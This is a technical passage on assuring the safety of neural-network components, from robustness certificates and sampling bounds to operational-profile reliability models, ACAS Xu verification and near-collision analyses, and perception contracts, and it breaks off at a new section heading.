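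Robustness in a small norm ball is a minimum requirement only for robustness over larger sets that contain the ball, because a counterexample in the ball is then also a counterexample in the larger set. A set of brightness changes does not contain the ball, and the Airbus network was robust to large brightness changes on most pictures but failed under small amounts of worst-case noise. Failure in a norm ball is therefore a serious warning if an attacker can edit individual pixels, but weaker evidence about a camera whose images are perturbed only by the weather.

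A set of this simple shape is sufficient when the disturbance has that shape. This is most likely for networks with a few measured inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. If the sensor's specification limits the error in each quantity, and tests support those limits, the possible inputs form a box around the measured values. A verifier can check the whole box. The premise that the certified perturbations are the ones that occur in use then depends on the sensor's accuracy, which engineers know how to test.

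Comparing a certificate with physical errors requires converting the units correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between physical quantities and the numbers a network receives. Suppose a program divides distance by 20,000 metres and direction by 360 degrees before passing them to the network. A distance error of 50 metres becomes 0.0025, and a direction error of 2 degrees becomes about 0.0056. A certificate with a single radius of 0.0025 would cover the first error but less than half of the second, so each input needs its own range.

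## From certified inputs to a failure rate in operation

The operational coverage premise is that the certified inputs support a conclusion about the failure rate per input. Suppose the road-sign team's certificates hold for the network in the car, the labels are right, and the perturbation sets contain the rain and glare of real roads. Each certificate still concerns one picture the team already has, whereas the car encounters new ones. The team needs a large enough sample to generalize from its certified pictures to others of the same kind, and it needs knowledge of the roads to generalize from those to the signs drivers pass.

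### How far a sample of certificates reaches

Suppose the team draws 100 pictures independently from a large collection and certifies all of them with the correct label. If a share u of the collection has no such certificate, the probability of 100 successes in a row is (1 − u)^100. This falls to 5 percent when u is 0.0295. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 3 percent of the collection lacks such a certificate. For larger samples in which every picture is certified with the correct label, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of pictures.

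| Independent pictures, all certified | 95% upper bound on the uncertified share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The car in the earlier example could tolerate one misread sign in 100,000, so the team would need the last row. In practice, some pictures always remain uncertified. With 9,000 of 10,000 pictures certified, the upper bound on the uncertified share is about 10.5 percent, and a larger sample would only bring the bound closer to 10 percent.

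Many uncertified pictures are classified correctly, so this is a very loose bound on the failure rate. The team could get a tighter bound by ignoring the certificates and counting errors. If the network misreads 100 of the same 10,000 pictures, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.2 percent. Certified accuracy can never give a tighter bound than ordinary accuracy on the same pictures. If the test pictures already include rain and glare in realistic amounts, ordinary accuracy is the better evidence.

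Certificates help when the pictures in operation differ from the test pictures in ways the tests didn't cover. If every picture in operation is one that could have been in the test set, plus some change within its perturbation set, the failure rate cannot exceed the uncertified share, no matter how often each change occurs.

All these figures assume that the pictures are independent. A camera that films one sign for four seconds at 25 frames per second produces 100 pictures, but they count as little more than one observation.

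### Certified accuracy varies between training runs

The bound for 100 pictures also applies only to one particular network. Le and Cao tested how much the share of certified pictures changes when developers train the same network again with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They trained ten small image classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They stopped training when a network reached 99.4 percent accuracy on the MNIST test set or 84 percent on the Mars one. Then they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test pictures, with a limit of five minutes per picture.

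| Pictures | Radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between test halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
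| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points in the share of inputs certified. The Mars networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

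Part of this contrast comes from the design. Stopping at a fixed test accuracy pushes all ten networks towards the same accuracy, which keeps that spread small. The radii also lie in a range where certificates disappear quickly. On MNIST, the average falls by about 30 points for each additional 0.001 of radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to networks whose safe radii differ by roughly a seventh. The networks therefore differ much less in safe radius than the standard deviation suggests, but a team that reports its results at one fixed radius would still see the large spread in certified results.

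The last column of the table reports a check for lucky seeds. Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into two halves and tested whether networks with many certificates on the first half also had many on the second. On MNIST they did, so the differences came from the networks rather than the choice of pictures. On the Mars pictures, the link was weak at most radii. At a correlation of 0.31, we would expect a network 10 points above average on one half to be only about 3 points above average on the other.

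With ten networks and 50 pictures per half, these correlations are very uncertain. A measured value of 0.31 from ten pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao call the work preliminary and plan to test more seeds and larger networks. The spread on MNIST is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the Mars results don't establish that good seeds fail to generalise.

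Le and Cao also compare the spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The MNIST spread clearly exceeds the largest improvement, 9.85 points. The Mars spread exceeds it only at the radius where that spread is largest, and not by a statistically significant margin. The comparison is indirect, because Le and Cao used ordinary training and one small type of network, but it is still a good reason to ask for results from several seeds before crediting a training method with a gain of a few points.

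A certificate for the network installed in the car is valid even if training with another seed would have produced fewer certificates. But if the team trains ten networks, picks the one with the most certificates and reports its figure from that comparison, the figure will probably be too high. The team should measure the chosen network again on fresh pictures.

### From test pictures to the operational profile

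More pictures from the same collection help little if the collection doesn't represent the signs that cars pass. Suppose all 100 certified pictures show signs in daylight, but 20 percent of the signs that cars pass are in the dark. The uncertified share is at most 3 percent in daylight but could be as high as 100 percent in the dark. The bound for all signs is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 100 = 22.4 percent, and a million more daylight pictures would only reduce it to about 20 percent.

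An operational profile therefore needs frequencies as well as a list of conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about autonomous vehicles and extends it to language models, where the profile also includes users' intentions, languages and expertise. It treats a public dataset as only a proxy for actual use until someone has established how the two are related. In an evaluation it cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. The weighted average would be 87 percent for a user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and 59 percent for a user with the opposite mix.

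The road-sign team could estimate its profile by recording what the cameras of a test fleet see, since estimating frequencies doesn't require labels for the signs. Measuring errors is harder because the team also needs to know the right answers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how assessors can sometimes recover these afterwards, using the example of a safety monitor that can allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later recordings can show whether that was safe. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to simulate what would otherwise have happened. For road signs, the team could compare the reading of a distant sign with a clear close-up a few seconds later.

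The records also need to show how the classifier failed, not only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad find that without this detail, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs cautiously. A log of the road-sign classifier should therefore distinguish a 30 sign read as 80 from an 80 sign read as 30.

### A reliability model made of cells

Dong and colleagues combine the operational profile with evidence about robustness in one formula for the failure rate per input. Divide all possible inputs into cells that do not overlap. The next input falls into exactly one of them, so the probability of an error is the sum, over all cells, of the probability of landing in the cell and then getting a wrong answer there:

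failure rate = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × error rate within it).

Suppose there are just three cells for the road-sign classifier:

| Cell | Probability | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| All signs | 1 | | 0.025 |

The failure rate is 0.025, or one sign in 40. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 0.14, because it gives low sun the same weight as clear daylight. Low sun is less common, but it still causes four fifths of the errors. If it occurred twice as often, at the expense of clear daylight, the failure rate would rise to 0.045, while the perfect result in the first cell and all the certificates would stay the same.

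The formula requires a probability, a correct label and an error rate for every cell. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier divides points in a square into two classes. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they use square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, none of which contains data points of both classes.

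The probabilities come from kernel density estimation, a standard technique that places a small bell curve on each data point and adds the curves up. The error rates come from running the classifier on random points in each cell and counting how often it disagrees with the cell's label. Together, these give an estimated failure rate of 0.0049. The classifier's error rate on the separate test data was 0.018, nearly four times as high.

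Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between their estimated failure rate and the test error to the classifier's robustness, which is not a sufficient explanation. Their method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If so, the test error also estimates the failure rate, and the two figures should roughly agree. Their upper confidence bound, 0.004899, is also well below the test error, and it is probably too tight. By their formula, the variance they report, 0.000004, would give a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

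One likely cause of the gap is how the method labels empty cells, which contain no data points. Because the correct class for such a cell is unknown, the method runs the classifier at random points in the cell and treats the most common output as correct. If the true class is red but the classifier outputs green at 90 percent of the points, the method labels the cell green and records an error rate of 10 percent, although the real rate is 90 percent. If the classifier wrongly outputs green everywhere in the cell, the recorded error rate is zero.

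The vote thus hides the largest errors, in places where there are no data to reveal them. Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs really badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more inputs in that case. A safety assessment is meant largely to find such regions, so assessors can't assume that there are none.

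The other assumptions are easier to defend in some applications than in others. The data must represent operational use, although developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class. The estimate of the smallest distance between classes must be correct, although new data can only reduce it. Inputs must be spread evenly within each cell, and the estimates for different cells must be independent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties and doubt that any equally rigorous method relies on weaker assumptions.

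### The same model for pictures

The space of possible pictures has far too many cells to test them all. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate how common it is by comparing those numbers with those of other pictures, and test the network in a random selection of regions around known pictures. They then average the error rates, giving more weight to regions they estimate to be more common.

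This appears to count the operational profile twice. If the pictures are a fair sample of use, common kinds of picture already appear more often, and a plain average would give the failure rate. In the three-cell example, applying the weights a second time would reduce the result from 0.025 to 0.004. On MNIST, the weighted estimates were also much lower than the plain averages.

In the experiments on a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, robustness training on attacked pictures lowered the detector's average precision, a common measure of accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss can make the component less reliable, even though it is more robust. The formula can capture this effect because it counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause.

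### Why a proof covers so little of a cell

All these experiments estimate robustness by sampling. Dong and colleagues mention proofs only as an option. If a verifier has proved that the classifier is right in part of a cell, they suggest using the size of that part to set a cautious error rate for the whole cell. (They write that the error rate would be the share of the cell inside the proved region, but it must be the share outside.)

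In two dimensions this works reasonably well. A proved square with half the width of the cell covers a quarter of it, so the error rate in the cell is at most 75 percent, and a few more proofs would cover most of the rest. An MNIST picture has 784 pixel values. If the certificate's radius is half the cell's, it covers half the range of each value, and therefore

(1/2)^784, or about 10^−236,

of the cell. The cautious error rate is then 100 percent for all practical purposes. At 99 percent of the cell's radius, the certificate would still cover only 0.04 percent of the cell. Certifying more pictures does not help, since no conceivable number of such regions would fill a noticeable part of the space.

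This calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the cell, which puts nearly all of them close to its edges. Real sensor noise is usually concentrated around the undisturbed picture. Suppose the noise in each of the 784 pixels is independent and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation one fifth of the certified radius. The noisy picture then stays inside the certified region 99.96 percent of the time. A single certificate can therefore be strong evidence about one scene with a known kind of noise, but it is very weak evidence about a cell full of arbitrary pictures. The dimension problem also disappears if the perturbation set has only one dimension. For a uniform change in brightness, for example, a proof for half the range of changes covers half the perturbation set.

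### Weighing proofs by probability

Researchers have since developed methods that use proofs directly in the weighted sum. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve and splits the input space into boxes. A verifier labels a box safe if it proves that the network always meets its requirement there, unsafe if it proves that the network always violates it, and undecided otherwise. If the safe boxes hold 97 percent of the probability and the unsafe ones 1 percent, the failure rate must lie between 1 and 3 percent.

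The program then splits the undecided box with the highest probability. To choose the cuts, it runs the network on random points to find the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, which limits the effort spent on boxes far from that boundary. It repeats this until the undecided probability is as small as the user wants. Li and colleagues report up to ten times the speed of basic branch and bound on benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket. *BaB-prob* (2025) also uses branch and bound for this problem, but splits on values inside the network, just before the activation functions.

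This method improves on a cell model that takes its labels from a vote among the network's own outputs, because a proof covers every point in a box and the requirement defines what is correct. It suits networks with a few measured inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but not image classifiers, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A bell curve also describes measurement noise around one situation better than it describes all the situations an aircraft meets, so a developer who used it for the operational profile would have to justify that choice.

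### Random changes instead of the worst one

A certificate fails if even one input in the perturbation set gets a different answer. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) recommends a less strict measure for settings without an attacker. This measure, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that the answer stays the same when the input changes at random, according to a stated distribution within a stated distance. Zhao argues that ordinary safety engineering accepts some risk, so the useful question is how large a share of changes alter the answer, not whether that share is exactly zero.

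The two measures can differ greatly. In the Airbus study, each counterexample for noise is one particular combination of changes to 1,024 pixels. Random noise might produce such a combination once in a billion tries or once in a hundred, and the counterexample alone does not show which. The difference matters a great deal for a camera operating in rain.

If the share of bad changes is moderate, a program can estimate it by trying changes at random. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, it needs about 300,000 tries per picture, none of which changes the answer. Several of the 15 papers in Zhao's overview use multilevel splitting to save time. The program first finds random changes that shrink the margin somewhat, then starts from those to find changes that shrink it further, and so on. If each of five steps succeeds one time in ten, the estimated probability for the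 whole chain is 1 in 100,000.

A probabilistic robustness result holds only for the stated distribution. An attacker will look for the combination that random noise almost never produces, so a certificate is the right tool if the car has to withstand attacks within a known limit. Probabilistic robustness, as usually defined, also measures only whether the answer stays the same, so a stable wrong answer still counts as robust.

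Averaging probabilistic robustness over many pictures gives a figure for the whole classifier. If the team uses true labels, draws the pictures from the operational profile and adds the noise that real cameras produce, this average is the probability of a correct answer in use. The method is then operational testing with artificial copies of each picture. The copies keep the original's label, so nobody has to label them, but they add no new signs. A thousand pictures with a thousand noisy copies each give a million runs, yet a type of sign that makes up 1 in 5,000 of those on the road will probably be missing from all of them.

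Zhao lists three problems that remain. The estimators have no common benchmark, nearly all the research concerns image classification, and nobody has a rigorous general method for using the results to support a claim about a whole system.

### Plain operational testing

The simplest way to get a failure rate is to test on representative inputs, without certificates. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a component that must miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs, and want 99.99 percent confidence that it does. They test it on 100,000 representative pictures of stop signs. If all the labels are right, the component passes with fewer than 149 misses, an observed rate of about 0.15 percent. The margin below 0.2 percent allows for chance variation in the sample.

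Kläs and colleagues then put a number on two common weaknesses of such tests. One is that cars may leave the conditions for which the test is representative, for example by crossing a border. They assume the worst, that the component always fails there:

failure rate ≤ test bound × (1 − share outside) + share outside.

If 0.05 percent of the inputs come from outside the intended conditions, the component's failure rate within them can be at most 0.15 percent to meet the target of 0.2 percent. The share of outside inputs is mostly an expert estimate, since nobody can sample all future conditions, but a reviewer can see the number and dispute it. The other weakness is wrong labels, each of which might hide a miss. If 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong, the number of misses allowed falls from 149 to 64, even if no inputs come from outside the intended conditions.

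This approach handles operational coverage better than any number of certificates because it measures the quantity the premise is about. It needs no assumption about how errors are distributed within cells, and it works for networks that no verifier can handle. However, very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider statistical testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. The car's limit of 1 in 100,000 is ten times stricter, and demonstrating it would take about 300,000 independent, correctly labelled signs without one dangerous misreading. A manufacturer with a large fleet might collect these, but it would have to start again after each retraining unless it could justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

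Assessors can reduce the burden by adding what they already believe about the component. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as being 90 percent confident that the classifier meets its design target. They then calculate the least favourable set of detailed beliefs consistent with these. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure in this way. Robustness certificates could in principle justify part of the initial confidence, but someone would have to show that networks with many certificates fail less often in use. The mixed results on fog, snow and brightness are not encouraging.

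### When a proof can support a reliability claim

One well-developed argument does lead from a proof to a low failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby developed it for systems such as the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. One channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, but the other is so simple that it might have none. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning it may never fail in a way that matters, however long it operates.

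Suppose the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and assessors estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, which has a probability of at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement.

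Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two channels like this, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The multiplication works here because whether a channel is perfect, meaning free of faults, does not depend on the demand.

A single component can benefit too. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability that it survives n independent demands as

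q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)^n,

where q is the probability that it has no faults and f is its failure rate if it has some. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays. If q is 0.99, the component has at least a 99 percent chance of surviving any number of demands. By contrast, a component that is known to fail once in 100,000 demands has only a 37 percent chance of surviving the first 100,000, and almost none of surviving a million. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, calls the idea a bridge between correctness, which proofs address, and the probabilities that system safety requires.

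A proof contributes by raising q, but local certificates can't do this for the road-sign classifier. The argument requires correct answers on every demand, while the certificates show only that answers are stable near 10,000 pictures. More decisively, a single dangerous failure in testing reduces q to zero, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require a new channel. The best of the road-sign networks in the 2026 competition misreads 3.55 percent of its test signs, so the probability that it is perfect is already zero.

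Simplicity matters for the same reason. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel. It describes the original result as covering special cases in which the channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

Proofs about ACAS Xu come closer, since they cover every situation in a region and concern what the aircraft should do. But a valid proof does not guarantee perfection, as Littlewood and Rushby explain, because the specification may be wrong. Assessors have to include that doubt in their probability of imperfection, together with doubts about the verifier and about anything the proof leaves out. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible values for this probability in a simple, thoroughly analysed channel.

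For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby propose proving the correctness of a simple monitor that watches a complex component and raises an alarm when it becomes unsafe. A car maker could do the same with a small program that rejects implausible speed limits. Such a program has a short specification and no training data, so a proof could cover everything it does.

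## From a component's failure rate to the safety of the system

The system effect premise is that, given the rest of the system, the component's failure rate keeps hazards acceptably rare. A failure rate per input measures how often individual answers are wrong. But a collision develops over seconds or minutes, while the component answers many times and other parts react. Engineers therefore have to trace how a wrong answer could cause harm and find out how often wrong answers occur together.

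### An underwater vehicle that has to keep its distance

Dong and colleagues worked from a component's failure rate to the safety of the system for a small underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipes and the power cables of wind farms. They simulated it in a water tank with six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the cage where the vehicle docks. A neural network recognises the objects in camera images. The vehicle must find every object on its list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the objects it inspects and dock safely.

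The safety analysis began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team applies guide words, such as "too late", "no value" or "wrong value", to each flow through a system. Misclassification is one cause of a wrong value in the data that pass from the object detector to the path planner. The possible consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The study also lists countermeasures, such as keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

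The next step links causes to consequences through chains of events. One chain leads from a misclassified object, through three intermediate events, to the loss of the safe distance. This chain then forms one path in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an unwanted event at the top. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. Engineers can work upwards from the components' failure probabilities to the probability of the top event, or downwards from a tolerable probability for the top event to the failure probabilities allowed for the components.

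An example with invented numbers shows the downward calculation, from the system's safety target to the network's error limit. The target allows the vehicle to lose its safe distance on at most 1 approach in 10,000. Thruster and control faults already account for 2 in 100,000, which leaves 8 in 100,000 for perception. If a separate obstacle check catches 99 out of 100 misclassifications, the network can misclassify the object on up to 8 approaches in 1,000.

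This multiplication is valid only if the check fails independently of the network. The vehicle's obstacle avoidance relies on depth estimates from a stereo camera, and cloudy water could spoil both these estimates and the classifier's images. If the check missed half of the misclassifications, the vehicle would lose its safe distance on about 4 approaches in 1,000, which is 40 times the target, even with no change in the classifier's failure rate.

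The calculation also needs a target to start from, because without one nobody can judge whether the classifier's failure rate is low enough. Dong and colleagues suggest using the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who presumably do these inspections now, much as civil aviation used historical accident rates. They warn that data on this performance may be lacking and urge manufacturers, operators and users to collect it. The French rule for railways, that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, would need the same data. The British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable doesn't need this baseline, but it doesn't provide a numerical target.

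A fault tree helps show which errors matter. Mistaking a gas tank for a gas canister may be harmless if the vehicle keeps the same distance from both, but mistaking the tank for the docking cage could bring the vehicle right up to it. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a certificate suited to this situation, called targeted robustness, which proves that one particular wrong answer cannot occur within the radius. It can hold where ordinary local robustness fails, because it still allows the answer to change in harmless ways.

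### Errors in successive pictures

Dong and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent when they estimate the failure rate, but this is rarely true of a camera. Suppose the road-sign car acts on a reading only if three consecutive frames agree, so that harm requires three wrong frames in a row. Each frame has a 0.025 probability of being wrong, the failure rate from the earlier example with three kinds of weather.

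| How the errors are related | Probability that all three frames are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 0.000016 |
| Same weather in all three frames, otherwise independent | About 0.0032 |
| Fully dependent | 0.025 |

The first figure is 0.025³. The second comes almost entirely from low sun, which affects 5 percent of signs and raises the error rate to 0.40, contributing 0.05 × 0.40³. In the last case, the network misclassifies a sign every time if it does so once, so the system failure rate stays at 0.025. The same component failure rate is compatible with system failure rates that differ by a factor of 1,600.

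Dependence between errors can reduce risk. If a single wrong frame were enough to cause harm, the probability of harm over three frames would be about 0.073 with independent errors and 0.025 with fully dependent ones.

A certificate for one frame does not show whether errors in successive frames are independent. As a car approaches a traffic sign, the sign becomes larger and moves within the picture, which usually puts the next frame outside the perturbation set. If the car is standing still, several frames may fall inside the set, and the certificate guarantees that they all get the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the errors are fully dependent, so greater robustness can make a repeated check less useful. The team has to measure how errors cluster in recordings of real drives.

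### What verifiers proved about the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks are the best test of the step from component to system, because verifiers can fully analyse them. ACAS Xu advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. The table was replaced by 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network according to the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. The network scores five options, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

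In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues listed ten properties that individual networks should have and tried to prove that the networks had them. The table shows seven of the properties.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
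| 2 | Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder straight ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network |

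The other three properties also require consistent advice in some region, and the verifier proved each for one network. Katz and colleagues accepted the failures of property 2 because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the original table, and they expected retraining to correct it. The 186 ACAS Xu problems in the annual verification competition still come from these ten properties. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

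Most of these properties are not local robustness properties. Properties 3 and 4 forbid one answer and allow any turn. Property 5 does require a constant answer, but it covers a whole type of encounter, and the designers specified which answer is right. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness separately, at five arbitrary points of one network. Three points were robust at a radius of 0.1, and the other two had counterexamples at 0.05. The success of verification on ACAS Xu is therefore little evidence of what local certificates contribute to safety.

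### Collisions despite the proofs

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other. This requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network's advice, the aircraft's response and the network's next advice through the whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system.

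The program rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which leaves a finite number of situations, and works backwards from every possible near collision. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether their advice would have led from there to the near collision. It repeats this until it reaches a starting point outside the system's range of about 18.5 kilometres, or until no earlier situation remains.

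The program usually found a near collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow protected aircraft, and the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but this does not prevent the near collision. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the protected aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back.

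A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near collision.

These results are consistent with the proofs, because each property concerns a single decision in a limited set of situations. A network can obey the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and still advise a turn too late or in the wrong direction. Whether a turn is good enough depends on the aircraft's speed and on the advice that follows, and the ten properties do not cover how these change over time.

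The premise requires hazards to be acceptably rare, not impossible, so the near collisions do not prove the system too dangerous to use. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft stayed at the same height throughout, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average, or 1 in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07 per batch. Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions uniformly from the permitted ranges, so these are not failure rates for real air traffic.

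Developers commonly judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them. A system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the case of the intruder from behind. An assessor therefore needs the counterexamples to see how the system can fail, and a realistic operational profile to judge how often it will do so.

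### Proofs about the whole encounter

The same backward search can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no route to a near collision, but it did find one when the speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

This result connects the network to the hazard in a way that no single-network property does, but it requires new assumptions about everything outside the network. The proof does not cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who hesitates. It also holds only for a system that rounds its inputs as the program does, so a developer would have to build that rounding into the aircraft. The program also checks for near collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks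 by 2,400 feet between checks, more than twice the width of the danger zone. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an existing proof for vertical collision avoidance, which shows that an aircraft stays safe indefinitely if its controller keeps within an envelope of permitted actions. It then checks whether the network keeps within that envelope. The property checked is still a property of a single network, but it is derived from the safety of the flight. The safety conclusion also depends on the physical model behind the envelope being right.

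Both approaches suit networks that receive a few physical measurements. For a network that receives camera images, a closed-loop proof would also need a model of the image the camera would take in every position and kind of weather.

### Contracts for perception

A perception contract specifies how large the error in the perception system's estimate may be for each true position of the vehicle, so engineers do not need to model images. They prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as every error is within the limit, and test separately whether the real perception system stays within it. A certificate could help with the second task if it limited how much an estimate can change, instead of showing that a category stays the same.

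Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known runway points in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. Their program built a contract from about 40,000 estimates under different brightness levels and sun angles. It then calculated every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates obeyed the contract. If any of those positions fell outside the safe corridor, the program removed the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and tried again.

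After 12 rounds, a proof covered the remaining conditions. All 30 simulated landings in those conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 landings in the excluded conditions were unsafe. Some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal brightness, but glare from the sun hid the runway.

The new assumption is that the perception system satisfies the contract, but only 92.4 percent of the sampled estimates were within the permitted error. During the 30 safe landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated the contract, or about 14 per landing, whereas the proof allows none. The landings suggest that the aircraft can tolerate some violations, but 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. Li and colleagues warn that the measured figure applies only if conditions in use resemble those in the sample.

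Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse while a car is driving. Given an estimate, such as the distance to the car in front, a second neural network computes which true situations could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were real. In 45 simulated scenarios where a cruise-control system had become unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 percent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the second network, which had not fully captured the real errors. The car's safety therefore depends on another learned component, which needs its own evidence.

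### Sorting predictions at run time

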